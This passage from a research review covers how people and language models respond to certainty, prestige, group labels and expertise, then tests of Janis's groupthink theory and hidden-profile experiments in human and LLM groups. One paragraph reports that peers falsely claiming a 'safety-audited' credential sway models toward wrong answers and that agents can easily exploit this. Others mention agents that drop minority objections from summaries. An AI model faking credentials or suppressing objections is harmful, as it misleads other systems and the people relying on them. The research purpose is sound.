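On every test, claiming certainty made the peers less persuasive to at least 21 of the 23 models. Hussain and Nielbo suggest that models treat a reason as evidence and a claim of certainty as grounds for suspicion. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it directly. Four peers who all insist they are certain may look like an attempt to mislead the model, in which case one confident peer might have a different effect.

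The 2024 study mainly tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, while Hussain and Nielbo's tested models with at least 14 billion, including releases up to 2026. Newer or larger models may be more likely to discount answers stated with unsupported certainty. The wording of the prompts could also matter. A confident sentence may persuade a model more than a bare answer because it reads more like a real opinion, but less than an equally natural sentence without the certainty. Testing the same models with both sets of prompts would help separate these explanations.

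In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, only peers who were wrong claimed to be certain, so the results don't show whether models would also discount a confident peer who was right. If they would, a well-calibrated agent would lose influence when it said it was certain, which is when the others would have most reason to follow it.

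## Prestige, authority and group membership

Besides hearing how sure a speaker sounds, listeners often know the speaker's reputation, title or group membership. These can be useful clues to whether the speaker is right, but people and language models also respond to them when they carry no information.

### Why people copy the prestigious

Someone who wants to learn hunting should copy the best hunter, but the best hunter can be hard to identify. A man who brings home a large animal may just have been lucky, and it could take months of watching to tell luck from skill. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, proposed that people save this effort by watching one another. Learners who have found a skilled hunter offer him respect, help and favours so that they can stay close to him. A newcomer who sees this can infer that the hunter is worth copying without having to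 judge his hunting.

Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, explain that deference is evidence of skill only when people give it freely. People also defer to bullies because they fear them.

The shortcut also requires that respected people are more skilled, and the evidence Jiménez and Mesoudi review is mixed. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, hunters with better reputations had better aim, could pull a heavier bow and knew more animal calls, though their eyesight was no sharper. But among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, men whom villagers named as important for their personal qualities didn't know significantly more about medicinal plants than others. The researchers counted the most common answer about each plant as correct, so they may have misjudged who knew most. In another Tsimane study, good hunters were widely respected but had no extra influence in settling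 village disputes, whereas men with schooling and fluent Spanish did.

### When deference misleads

A reputation earned in one field may be a poor guide to ability in another. Henrich and Gil-White expected people to defer to prestigious people outside their field anyway, because a learner can't easily tell which of a great hunter's habits make him successful. It might be his bow, his diet or how well he sleeps, so the safest course is to copy everything, even useless habits such as carrying a magic charm. The same tendency could explain why people listen to actors' opinions on medicine.

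Experiments suggest that people are selective about whom they copy. In *Trusting the experts* (Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan, 2021), people played a quiz on several topics and could copy one another's answers. Players strongly preferred to copy those whom others had copied on the same topic. When they could see only how often others had been copied on a different topic, they preferred using that information to having none. This is reasonable if people who are good at one topic tend to be good at others.

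Prestige can also result from copying, as in an information cascade. If 97 of a guitar teacher's 100 pupils signed up only because she seemed to be in demand, her popularity reflects only three pupils' opinions of her. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task* predicts that the number of times others have copied a player will be useful only if the earlier copiers could see how well that player had scored.

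People sometimes keep relying on an indirect clue when they have a direct one. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe a 2012 experiment in which players designed virtual arrowheads and could copy other players' designs. Players tended to copy the designs that others had looked at longest. In the last of three stages, they could also see each design's score. They then relied about equally on scores and viewing times, although viewing times were unrelated to success. They may have kept up a habit from the first two stages, when they had no scores to go by.

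### One paper under two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how much a famous name affects expert reviewers. Two members of the team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written a finance paper together. Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua, who was early in his career, had 42. Both worked at the same university, so reviewers couldn't be responding to a difference in affiliation.

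A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript then showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. This produced 313 reviews:

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision | Agreed that the data supported the conclusions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% | 21% |
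| None | 48.2% | 23.6% | 36% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% | 58% |

The last column is the most surprising, because all the reviewers saw the same data and conclusions. They had little reason to flatter Smith, who would never learn who they were. Most of them probably believed the paper was better when it had his name on it.

Reviewers who accepted an invitation naming Inoua were more lenient than those who learned his name later, and their recommendations no longer differed significantly from recommendations on the anonymous version. Smith's advantage remained when the invitation named him. His name also made people more willing to review. Of those who replied, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named him, compared with 30.7% when it named nobody.

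This was a single manuscript, and few pairs of co-authors differ so much in fame. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers many more papers, 21,535 from 71 computer science conferences, and reports that newcomers to a conference were underrepresented where reviewers could see authors' names. But conferences choose their own reviewing rules, so those that show names may also differ in other ways that affect newcomers.

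### How much a name should count

An author's record is evidence of a manuscript's quality. *Factors affecting time to publication in information science* summarises the sociologist Robert Merton's view that earlier judgments have already validated eminent scientists' work. On this view, reviewers who saw Smith's name were right to be more favourable, because they had a relevant fact that reviewers of the anonymous manuscript lacked.

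We can estimate roughly how good Smith's record would have to be to justify the reviewers' response to his name. Suppose we treat the share of reviewers who recommended rejection as one reviewer's probability that the paper deserved it. Smith's name then multiplied the odds in the paper's favour by 3.2, and Inoua's name halved them. If half of all submissions deserve to get past the first review, the response to Smith would be justified if 76% of papers by authors like him deserve to, which is quite believable. The response to Inoua would be justified if only 33% of papers by authors like him deserve to, which is harder to accept, because his 42 citations show a short record, not a bad one. The experiment can't show whether either response was justified, because nobody knows how good the paper was.

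A name can distort a group's decision even if a single reader would be right to give it this much weight. Suppose that two reviewers and the editor all know that Smith wrote the paper, and each multiplies the odds by 3.2 because of his record. If the editor then treats the three opinions as independent, Smith's record has multiplied the odds by 33 rather than 3.2. If the reviewers don't see the name, the editor can count it once. Smith's record may also be inflated, if journals accepted some of his earlier papers partly because of his name.

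### Majorities from one's own group

Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990), in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, repeated Asch's experiment but varied the group that the majority appeared to belong to. According to InThinking's *Abrams et al (1990)*, a teaching page, 50 students took part, each with three of the experimenters' accomplices, who posed either as fellow psychology students or as students of ancient history. Subjects who answered in public gave the majority's wrong answer 58% of the time when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from the other.

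With only about a dozen students in each condition, these figures are imprecise, but a gap of 50 points is too large to dismiss. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from trusting one's own group and how much from distrusting the other. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani compare both figures with a neutral rate of 32%, but that rate is Asch's, and the 1990 experiment had no majority without a group label.

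Psychology students don't see lines better than historians do, so group membership was poor evidence of who was right, though it may have seemed like good evidence to the subjects. Abrams and colleagues found that subjects felt more uncertain when their own group contradicted them. We expect people like us to see what we see, so their disagreement puzzles us more than a stranger's, which we can easily attribute to some difference between us. Normative influence probably mattered too, because answering in public seemed to move subjects toward their own group's answers and away from the other group's.

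### Group labels and language models

Soffer and colleagues modelled their experiment on this one. They tested 12 open-weight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, including science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's line-comparison task. Each model saw seven peers give the same wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly on its own. The prompt assigned the model to a group in one sentence, and each peer's answer was labelled with a group.

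The researchers used three kinds of group: an arbitrary Group Blue and Group Green, AI systems and humans, and the model's own family and GPT models. With unlabelled peers, the models gave up their correct answer for the peers' wrong one 13.3% of the time. The table shows the averages with labels, including versions in which one of the seven peers was an ally who gave the correct answer:

| Group giving the wrong answer | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
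| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

The models responded to group labels in the same direction as the students, but the gap between the influence of their own group and that of the other group was 9 points instead of 50. Most of the gap came from giving less weight to the other group. The least meaningful label had the largest effect, since a unanimous Group Green swayed models in Group Blue only 4.2% of the time. Models followed a human majority 11.8% of the time, not significantly less than an unlabelled one. They may have treated unlabelled participants in a study as human, or their training may have taught them to give weight to people's views.

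The figure of 21.4% is hard to justify as a response to evidence, because an extra vote for the right answer made the models more likely to give the wrong one when that vote came from the other group. When six AI peers were wrong and one human was right, models sided with the AI peers 20.0% of the time, compared with 17.4% when all seven peers were AIs. A single outsider may make the group boundary more noticeable, or the models may treat an outsider's support for an answer as a reason to avoid it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Asch's students, by contrast, conformed far less when they had an ally.

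Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of these effects. Conformity to unlabelled peers fell to 6.7%, and the rates for peers from the model's own group (8.1%) and the other group (5.6%) no longer differed significantly from it. An ally from the other group no longer increased conformity to a wrong majority from the model's own group. The one clear effect that remained was that an ally from the model's own group cut conformity to a wrong majority from the other group to 3.9%.

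Soffer's team also gave peers a safety credential, describing them as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited". When the prompt didn't mention the model's own status, models followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time if the majority had the credential and 6.2% if it didn't. Conformity was highest, at 35.8%, when the majority had the credential and the one correct peer did not. The credential resembles prestige from the wrong field, because passing a safety audit is little evidence that a system knows chemistry. It is also easy to exploit, since an agent can falsely claim it and the model can't check.

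### Experts, friends and other models

A claim of expertise is more relevant to whether an answer is right. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes-or-no questions from three tests. The prompt said that one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or other language models had all given the same answer, which was right half the time. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine others had given it, and how often they were wrong with no peers:

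| Test | No peers (range across models) | Nine language models | Nine experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension (BoolQ) | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| Multi-step reasoning (StrategyQA) | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| Moral judgment (ETHICS) | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

Nine language models therefore had only a small effect on the two factual tests, and nine friends had about the same effect. Experts had a much larger effect. They were no more accurate than the others, but nothing in the prompts showed this, so it made sense to give them more weight.

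The researchers also measured how the peers changed the probabilities that Llama 3.3 70B gave to "yes" and "no" on the reading test. When the peers were wrong, nine experts multiplied the odds on their answer by about 2,900 on average, compared with 40 for nine language models and 10 for nine friends. By List's formula, these amounts are correct for nine independent sources who are each right 71%, 60% and 56% of the time, respectively. The model's apparent trust in a single expert was therefore modest, but it could still be too swayed by nine experts who were not independent, such as nine who had all learned from the same textbook.

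Bajaj and Tiganj then showed the tested models opposing answers from one human and one language model. When the human was an expert, the tested models changed their own answer on only 7% of factual questions and 13% of moral ones. When they did change, they moved to the expert's answer 91% of the time on reading, 95% on reasoning and 81% on moral judgment. When the human was a friend, they moved to the friend's answer only 28% to 40% of the time. The models evidently responded to the source's expertise, not to its being human. This may also be why workplace titles such as "team leader" had so little added effect in Qu and colleagues' experiments with small models, since they indicate rank more than knowledge.

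A language model may rate one source as more trustworthy but follow another. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) tested older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and versions of Llama 3 and Claude 3. The models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but when they had to bet on one or the other, they tended to choose the algorithm. This preference was weakest for predicting heart disease, where they still chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the human 35%.

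### People in groups with AI agents

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied how people respond when some members of their group are AI agents. Each group had 24 members, a mix of people recruited at Chinese universities and agents running on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-32B. In each of 40 rounds, members met a random partner, and both described the same abstract shape in one sentence. They then saw each other's sentence and earned more for more similar sentences. People knew that a partner might be an AI, but not which partners were.

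Afterwards, people reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner had been human or AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to adopt the partner's description. They were less willing to adopt descriptions they thought came from an AI, rating them 0.46 points lower after adjusting for the description's length and its similarity to their own and the group's. They were more willing to adopt descriptions typical of the group, with ratings rising 0.23 points for each standard deviation closer to the group's average.

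These two tendencies conflict when agents supply much of the group's typical wording. The agents were copies of one model and described the shape similarly from the start, while people's descriptions varied more. In groups where at least a third of the members were agents, people moved further towards the agents' original wording than the agents moved towards people's. The group with 12.5% agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit". The group with 75% agents settled on words such as "triangle" and "square", and its human members agreed less with the final description.

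The game had no correct description and paid people for matching, so adopting the group's wording was not a mistake. The evidence for resistance to AI is also indirect. People rated their willingness after the game, and some may have guessed that a partner was an AI because they disliked a stiff, geometric description. Chen and colleagues report that the resistance weakened and even reversed when agents were in the large majority, but only six people took part in that condition.

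## Groupthink: Janis's theory and its tests

A cabinet or board decides as a group, so when one member keeps quiet about a doubt, the others can't consider it. Irving Janis of Yale University wanted to explain why such groups sometimes make terrible decisions even when their members are able. He compared four American foreign-policy disasters with two successes and published his theory of groupthink in a 1972 book. The revised edition in 1982 added the Watergate cover-up as a fifth disaster.

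### From a close-knit group to a bad decision

*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out the theory as a chain of causes that starts with cohesion, roughly that members like one another and value belonging to the group. Janis thought cohesion was necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. The risk rises if the group is cut off from outsiders, if its leader pushes a favoured option, if it has no methodical way of comparing options, or if its members share a background and ideology. Stress raises the risk further, especially when an outside threat is serious and nobody expects to find a better plan than the leader's. Low self-esteem after recent failures or during a moral dilemma also raises it.

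Under these conditions, members want agreement so much that they stop appraising the options realistically. This produces eight symptoms, including self-censorship and an illusion of unanimity. The symptoms cause defects in the decision process. The group considers few options and objectives, doesn't re-examine its preferred option or those it has rejected, seeks little information, favours facts that support its choice and makes no plan in case that choice fails. These defects make a good outcome less likely, but still possible.

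In *Groupthink*, an early version of his argument, Janis notes that people who feel accepted by a group are less afraid of being punished for disagreeing, but feel a stronger inner urge to avoid splitting the group. This urge inclines them to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. Janis therefore didn't think members kept quiet mainly out of fear. In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, the wish to avoid splitting the group is a normative motive, but it leads to a real change of belief.

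### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961, CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at Cuba's Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within days. President John F. Kennedy and his advisers had approved the plan. Much of Janis's evidence comes from the historian Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser who objected to the invasion in a memorandum but said little in the meetings.

| Symptom | Evidence Janis gives |
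| --- | --- |
| Illusion of invulnerability | The group believed it could hide the American role, even after news of the plan began to leak |
| Belief in the group's own morality | Senator William Fulbright spoke against the plan, and Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions |
| Stereotypes of the enemy | Members assumed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force, that his army was weak and that he couldn't put down an uprising |
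| Pressure on dissenters | Kennedy let CIA officials rebut each doubt at once, and didn't call on Schlesinger when he asked members for their votes |
| Self-censorship | Schlesinger later reproached himself for raising only "a few timid questions" |
| Illusion of unanimity | Schlesinger recalled an "atmosphere of assumed consensus", although Kennedy and his two senior secretaries held widely differing assumptions |
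| Mindguards, who shield the group from unwelcome information | Secretary of State Dean Rusk didn't pass on three officials' strong objections |

Janis illustrated the eighth symptom, shared rationalisation, with other cases. Before the bombing of North Vietnam, for instance, some officials predicted that six weeks of it would bring peace talks. When someone asked what would happen if it didn't, the answer was that another four weeks would.

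The evidence for the later steps of the chain is fairly direct. The group failed to seek information, since nobody questioned the CIA's three assumptions about Castro's forces, all of which were wrong. Janis conceded that faulty intelligence deserved much of the blame.

The evidence that cohesion causes groupthink is weaker. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy had essentially the same advisers as for the Bay of Pigs invasion a year earlier, but he changed how they worked, and they decided well. Janis used this comparison to show that groups can prevent groupthink. But if the same people could be close-knit and careful in 1962, cohesion can't explain why they were careless in 1961. The improvement might have come from the better procedures or from the lesson of the first failure.

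Schlesinger's silence also fits Janis's account badly. He had formed his objections and put them in writing, so he hadn't lost the ability to criticise the plan. The psychologist Clark McCauley reanalysed Janis's cases in 1989 and found signs of compliance (public agreement without private conviction) in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions.

In 1998, Roderick Kramer of Stanford University reconsidered the same two decisions using declassified documents, oral histories and newer memoirs. He concluded that Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson had judged their options mainly by the political consequences, especially the risk of political losses and damage to their reputations. In his view, the wish to preserve a close-knit group mattered less than Janis had thought.

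Some of Janis's own evidence fits Kramer's political reading. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him to stop objecting because "the President has made up his mind". Janis counted this as mindguarding, but Robert Kennedy was also describing a decision the president had already made. Political motives don't explain why Rusk withheld other people's warnings or why the advisers didn't challenge weak assumptions. Kramer's account therefore explains the president's desire for the invasion better than it explains why so few people tried to talk him out of it.

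### Tests on historical decisions

Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992), in *Assessing political group dynamics*, tested the theory on Janis's seven decisions and three more that he had suggested as candidates. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, calls this the most rigorous study of historical cases. For each case, the researchers sorted a set of statements by how well they described the group, from the viewpoint of historians who had written about it. They compared the result with the pattern expected from an ideal case of groupthink or of careful decision-making.

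The comparison confirmed Janis's classification of all seven of his cases. It added the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany to the groupthink cases, but not the American attempts to rescue the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* and the hostages in Iran.

Tetlock's team then estimated the strength of each link in the chain. Faults in organisation and procedure were strongly linked to the wish for agreement, the wish for agreement to the symptoms, and the symptoms to the defects. Cohesion and stress were only weakly linked to the wish for agreement. Ten cases are very few for estimating so many links, and historians know how each decision turned out. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who learn of a bad outcome infer that the process was bad too. Hindsight could therefore make the later links look stronger than they were, but it doesn't obviously explain why cohesion's link was so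 weak.

A 1987 study that Janis co-wrote supports the last step in his theory, that poor decision-making leads to worse outcomes. The researchers scored 19 international crises for defects in the American decision process, and crises with more defects tended to end worse for American interests. This shows that careful procedure matters, whether groupthink or something else makes a group careless.

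### Laboratory experiments on leaders and cohesion

Experimenters can vary cohesion and leadership separately, which history doesn't do. In 1977, Matie Flowers put 160 students in groups of four and gave them a crisis at a school to resolve. Some groups consisted of friends and others of strangers. Flowers had trained some leaders to invite discussion and others to press for their own solution. Later experiments by Eugene Fodor and Terry Smith, and by Carrie Leana, also varied both factors:

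| Experiment | Groups | How cohesion varied | Effect of cohesion | Effect of a directive or power-seeking leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers (1977) | 40 | Friends or strangers | None | Fewer solutions and facts |
| Fodor and Smith (1982) | 40 | Chance of a prize for the best group, or no prize | None | Fewer proposals and facts |
| Leana (1985) | 52 | 15 weeks of classwork together, or strangers | Less self-censorship | Fewer solutions |

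Leana's result for cohesion is the opposite of Janis's prediction, but it makes sense if people speak more freely among those they know. Her groups also tended to accept a directive leader's solution even though members privately agreed with it less, which again looks like compliance.

A defender of Janis could reply that a prize or a few weeks of classwork doesn't create the loyalty of a president's inner circle. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), tried to get closer to the theory. They asked 60 groups of three students how to help an assembly line slowed down by an ageing worker. To create cohesion, they gave some groups a name and had them list what they had in common, while the others listed their differences. To create a threat, they told half the groups that a camera was recording them, and that training classes would see the tapes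 of groups that worked badly. Two judges rated the solutions from 1 to 7:

| | Low cohesion | High cohesion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low threat | 2.32 | 3.40 |
| High threat | 3.87 | 2.39 |

Under threat, the cohesive groups did much worse than the others, as the theory predicts, but groups with neither cohesion nor threat did just as badly. Contrary to the theory, no symptom of groupthink was most pronounced in groups with both cohesion and threat, and members of cohesive groups felt more comfortable about disagreeing. People affected by groupthink might not notice it, so their own reports are weak evidence about the symptoms.

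In a further experiment, groups that faced both conditions did better when a distraction gave them a ready excuse for failure. Turner's team concluded that such groups decide badly because they are trying to protect a good image of themselves. This explanation keeps Janis's idea that groups under stress protect their self-esteem, but drops most of his causal chain.

### Which parts of the theory hold

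The psychologist Won-Woo Park reviewed 16 studies in 1990 and found that researchers had tested only a few of the theory's variables, often with poor measures. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) reports that Park tested all 24 variables in 2000, using 64 groups of four students, and confirmed only two of 23 predictions. This was not a fair test of a theory about cabinets in a crisis, because the groups were newly formed and their decisions had no real consequences. However, no fairer test has supported the theory's full causal chain.

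Aldag and Fuller had already concluded that no study had tested the whole theory and that none had found every result it predicted. Esser was more sympathetic but agreed that cohesion, at least in the sense of mutual liking, is a poor predictor of groupthink. He cited an analysis of nine laboratory studies that found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. Part of the problem is that "cohesion" can mean either liking the other members or wanting to belong to the group. In 1974, Bertram Raven found that many of the men around President Richard Nixon during Watergate disliked one another, though all of them badly wanted to belong. Janis replied that the core group was smaller and friendlier than Raven had assumed.

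Janis's claim that directive leaders promote groupthink has more support. Four of the five laboratory studies in Esser's review supported it, and the fifth had mixed results. In a later experiment, reported in *Testing the groupthink model*, groups whose leaders promoted their own solution showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided faster. Aldag and Fuller object that the link between directive leadership and groupthink is close to true by definition, since a leader who discourages alternatives will hear fewer of them. This objection is fair for the number of solutions proposed, but it applies less to Leana's finding that members went along with solutions they privately doubted.

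The evidence on procedure also supports Janis's theory. Three of four experiments in Esser's review found at least some harm from poor procedures. In one of them, groups that had to be unanimous made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority. Too few studies have tested isolation from outsiders to support a firm conclusion.

Researchers disagree about how much these partial successes support the theory. Janis held that a case counts as groupthink only if it shows nearly all the symptoms, along with the conditions that precede them and the defects that follow. By that standard, the theory has failed most of its tests. Esser prefers to treat groupthink as a syndrome, which doctors can diagnose without finding every symptom. But a syndrome's symptoms have to occur together, and nobody has shown that these do. On one questionnaire with a separate scale for each symptom, answers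 to questions about the same symptom agreed so poorly that the scales' reliability ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect.

### Groupthink in ordinary groups

In 2005, the psychologist Robert Baron offered a different explanation for the experiments' disappointing results. He argued that ordinary groups commonly suppress dissent, overestimate how far they agree and move towards more extreme positions, so these symptoms don't require a crisis or an isolated inner circle. If cohesive groups and comparison groups both show the symptoms, an experiment will find little difference between them. Baron proposed much less demanding conditions for the symptoms, such as members who identify with the group and feel unsure of their own judgment.

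Asch's experiments support part of this argument, since his students hid their opinions from people they had no special bond with. Leana's finding that strangers censored themselves more also supports it. But if most groups show the symptoms, the symptoms can't explain why the Bay of Pigs ended in disaster when so many ordinary decisions don't.

Esser thinks the theory's main value has been to stimulate ideas about how groups decide. It may also still be useful as a list of warning signs, though some symptoms are better warnings than others. Aldag and Fuller point out that confidence and pressure to agree occur in many groups, and may help when the majority is right, whereas self-censorship and mindguards are more distinctive. These two symptoms also most clearly deprive a group of information. Kennedy's advisers could have been confident and still heard the three officials' objections if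 Rusk had passed them on.

### How groupthink differs from cascades and conformity

In an information cascade, private signals stay hidden because people see only one another's choices. Kennedy's advisers sat in the same room and could have explained their reasons, but they were unwilling to. The two kinds of group should also respond differently to bad news. A small piece of public evidence can end a cascade, but a group with Janis's symptoms explains such evidence away, as Kennedy's advisers did when their secret began to leak.

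Conformity can contribute to groupthink, but each can occur without the other. People can conform without making a joint decision or following a bad process. Groupthink can occur without anyone changing an answer to fit in, for example if every member liked a plan from the start and nobody looked for its faults because doing so would spoil the mood.

### Whether groups of language models can have groupthink

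Researchers also apply Janis's term to language-model agents. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites GILCID, a measure of groupthink among agents that Lin, Yan and colleagues introduced in 2026. Whether the term fits these agents depends on which part of Janis's theory is meant.

Several of the conditions apply literally to groups of agents, which can lack outside information, follow no set procedure or have a dominant leader. *Consistent but Biased* studied agents that chaired clinical decisions and found that chair personas made the decisions vary less but lean more consistently one way. The agents in a group can also be more alike than the members of any human group, because they may all be copies of one model.

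Cohesion is harder to apply to language models. The White House aides Raven described badly wanted to stay in the group, but an agent that remembers nothing between meetings has no membership to lose. A developer can tell agents that they belong together, much as Turner and colleagues did with students by giving them name tags. Experiments by Bito's and Soffer's groups show that such labels can change models' answers, but not that the models value the group.

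Self-censorship is easier to test. Researchers could show the same discussion to two copies of a model and ask one for a private answer and the other for an answer that the group will see. A consistent difference would suggest that the model withholds something in public. This would be better evidence than a switch to the peers' answer, which may reflect a real change of view. Bito's secret and named ballots come close to this test, but the prompt told the models which fruit they preferred, so they weren't hiding an opinion they had formed themselves.

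*GroupToM-Bench* (2026) cites Weng and colleagues' benchmark as evidence that social pressure can distort models' outputs independently of their internal preferences. But that benchmark can't show whether a model changed its view or only hid it. Withheld facts would be clearer evidence than withheld opinions, and hidden-profile experiments, in which each member knows something the others don't, can detect when facts are withheld.

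Other symptoms can have the same effect in a group of agents without the same cause. An agent that drops the minority's objections when it summarises a discussion does what Rusk did, though it needn't be protecting anyone. Software that treats an agent's silence as agreement also creates a false unanimity. But it is only an analogy to say that a group of agents has morale, a sense of invulnerability or a need for relief from stress. A model may write "this plan can't fail" because its training text contains such sentences, whether or not it has any anxiety to relieve.

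*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) argues that Janis's symptoms follow from the structure of a debate among agents that share the same parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and receive no new information from outside, rather than from how developers happen to train models. If each round depends only on the one before, later rounds can't add information about the right answer and may lose some. The group may still become more accurate by making better use of the information it has. The argument could explain why copies of a model agree without learning anything, but it doesn't require loyalty or suppressed doubts, so it describes something closer to shared error than to groupthink.

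The same caution applies to agents that defer to whoever speaks first. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives an invented example of agents planning a product launch. One agent argues early for social-media campaigns, the others go along, and the plan leaves out trade shows that would have reached the target market better. Conformity is enough to explain this. Groupthink would be the better word if the other agents had seen the case for trade shows but withheld it. A developer could then improve the plan by drawing out their objections, which wouldn't help if every agent had the same blind spot.

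## Group discussion among people and among language models

Dean Rusk kept three officials' objections from the rest of Kennedy's group. Even when nobody hides anything, a group can miss much of what its members know, because they spend the discussion on facts they all knew before it began.

### Hidden profiles

Three managers are choosing between two applicants, A and B. There are 11 equally important facts about them, four in favour of A and seven in favour of B. All three managers know the four facts that favour A, but they share only one of the seven that favour B. Each manager also knows two facts in B's favour that the others don't:

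| | Facts favouring A | Facts favouring B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each manager alone | 4 | 3 |
| All three together | 4 | 7 |

Each manager arrives preferring A, although together they know enough to see that B is better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. If the managers voted before any discussion, they would all choose A, but their agreement would be poor evidence for A because all three votes rest on the same four facts.

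Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested how groups of four students pool information that only some members have. Each group chose the best of three invented candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, while each rival had four of each. In 18 groups, everyone read all the facts. In the others, each member read all of the best candidate's bad points but only two of the good ones, along with a flattering selection of facts about one or both rivals. Each of these groups still had all the facts between them, and the researchers warned everyone that other members might have different information.

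The best candidate won in 83% of the fully informed groups but in only 18% of the 38 partially informed groups. Where the facts favoured one particular rival, discussion raised that rival's support from 61% to 75%. In 52 of the 56 decisions, the winner had started with the most supporters or tied for the most. In each of the seven partially informed groups that chose the best candidate, at least two members had preferred that candidate from the start.

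In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod reviewed 65 studies of hidden profiles. According to *Consilience* (2026), they found that groups discussed far more shared than unshared information and were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

### Why groups repeat what everyone knows

A fact that more people know is more likely to come up. If each manager has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that only one manager knows comes up 30% of the time, and one that all three know comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). On average, the managers would mention 2.6 of the four facts for A and 2.5 of the seven for B, so the applicants would sound evenly matched. A manager who added only the facts that were new to her would end up with about 4.2 for B and four for A, almost a tie.

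Stasser and Titus argued that group members' preferences tilt the discussion further, because members remember and mention facts that support the option they already favour. Their memory tests fit this explanation. After the discussion, students with partial information recalled more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand. They didn't recall significantly more of the winner's bad points, although they could have learned these from one another.

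People may also trust a shared fact more because several members can confirm it. Caution about an unshared fact is reasonable if the one person who knows it may have misremembered, but agreement adds little if everyone read the same sheet. People also seem to think better of a colleague who tells them things they already know, which rewards members for sticking to shared facts.

Repeating shared facts may matter less than failing to mention unshared ones. Winquist and Larson (*Information pooling*, 1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Repetition may still do some harm, since Van Swol, Savadori and Sniezek (2003) found that people were more likely to switch to the better option when nobody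 repeated the shared facts.

People tend to judge new facts in light of the option they already prefer. Experiments suggest that, for this reason, almost half of groups would choose wrongly even if their members shared every fact they had.

### Group polarization

Discussion often moves a group further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarization. One explanation, the persuasive arguments theory of Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur, is that members hear new reasons for the side they favour. Suppose three managers are choosing between applicants A and B. They all know the same four facts for A and four for B, and each also knows a different fifth fact for B. Each manager starts with five facts for B and four for A, but together they have seven for B and four for A. If each fact doubles the odds on the applicant it favours, a full discussion should move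 every manager's odds on B from 2 to 1 to 8 to 1, so the group is right to become more extreme.

The other explanation is social comparison, which would be a form of normative influence. People want to hold the view their group values at least as firmly as the other members do, so they shift their position when they learn where the others stand, even if they hear no new reasons.

Discussion can apparently shift a group's preferences without introducing new facts. In Stasser and Titus's fully informed groups, support for the best candidate rose from 67% to 85% during discussion, although everyone had already read all the information. Social comparison could explain this, but so could selective reminders, because these students recalled fewer of the winner's bad points afterwards. The percentages show how many people preferred each candidate, not how strongly, so they are only indirect evidence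 about polarization.

### Hidden profiles in language models

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents must choose between evacuating people over a bridge, through a tunnel or up a hill. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails up the hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a huge fire is blocking the truck. Together, the four private facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, but an agent that knows only one of them can't tell that it matters.

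The researchers tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, in groups of copies of one model. They also tested people on three of the tasks:

| Who took part | Partial facts, before discussion | Partial facts, after discussion | All facts, no discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8–22% | 30.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
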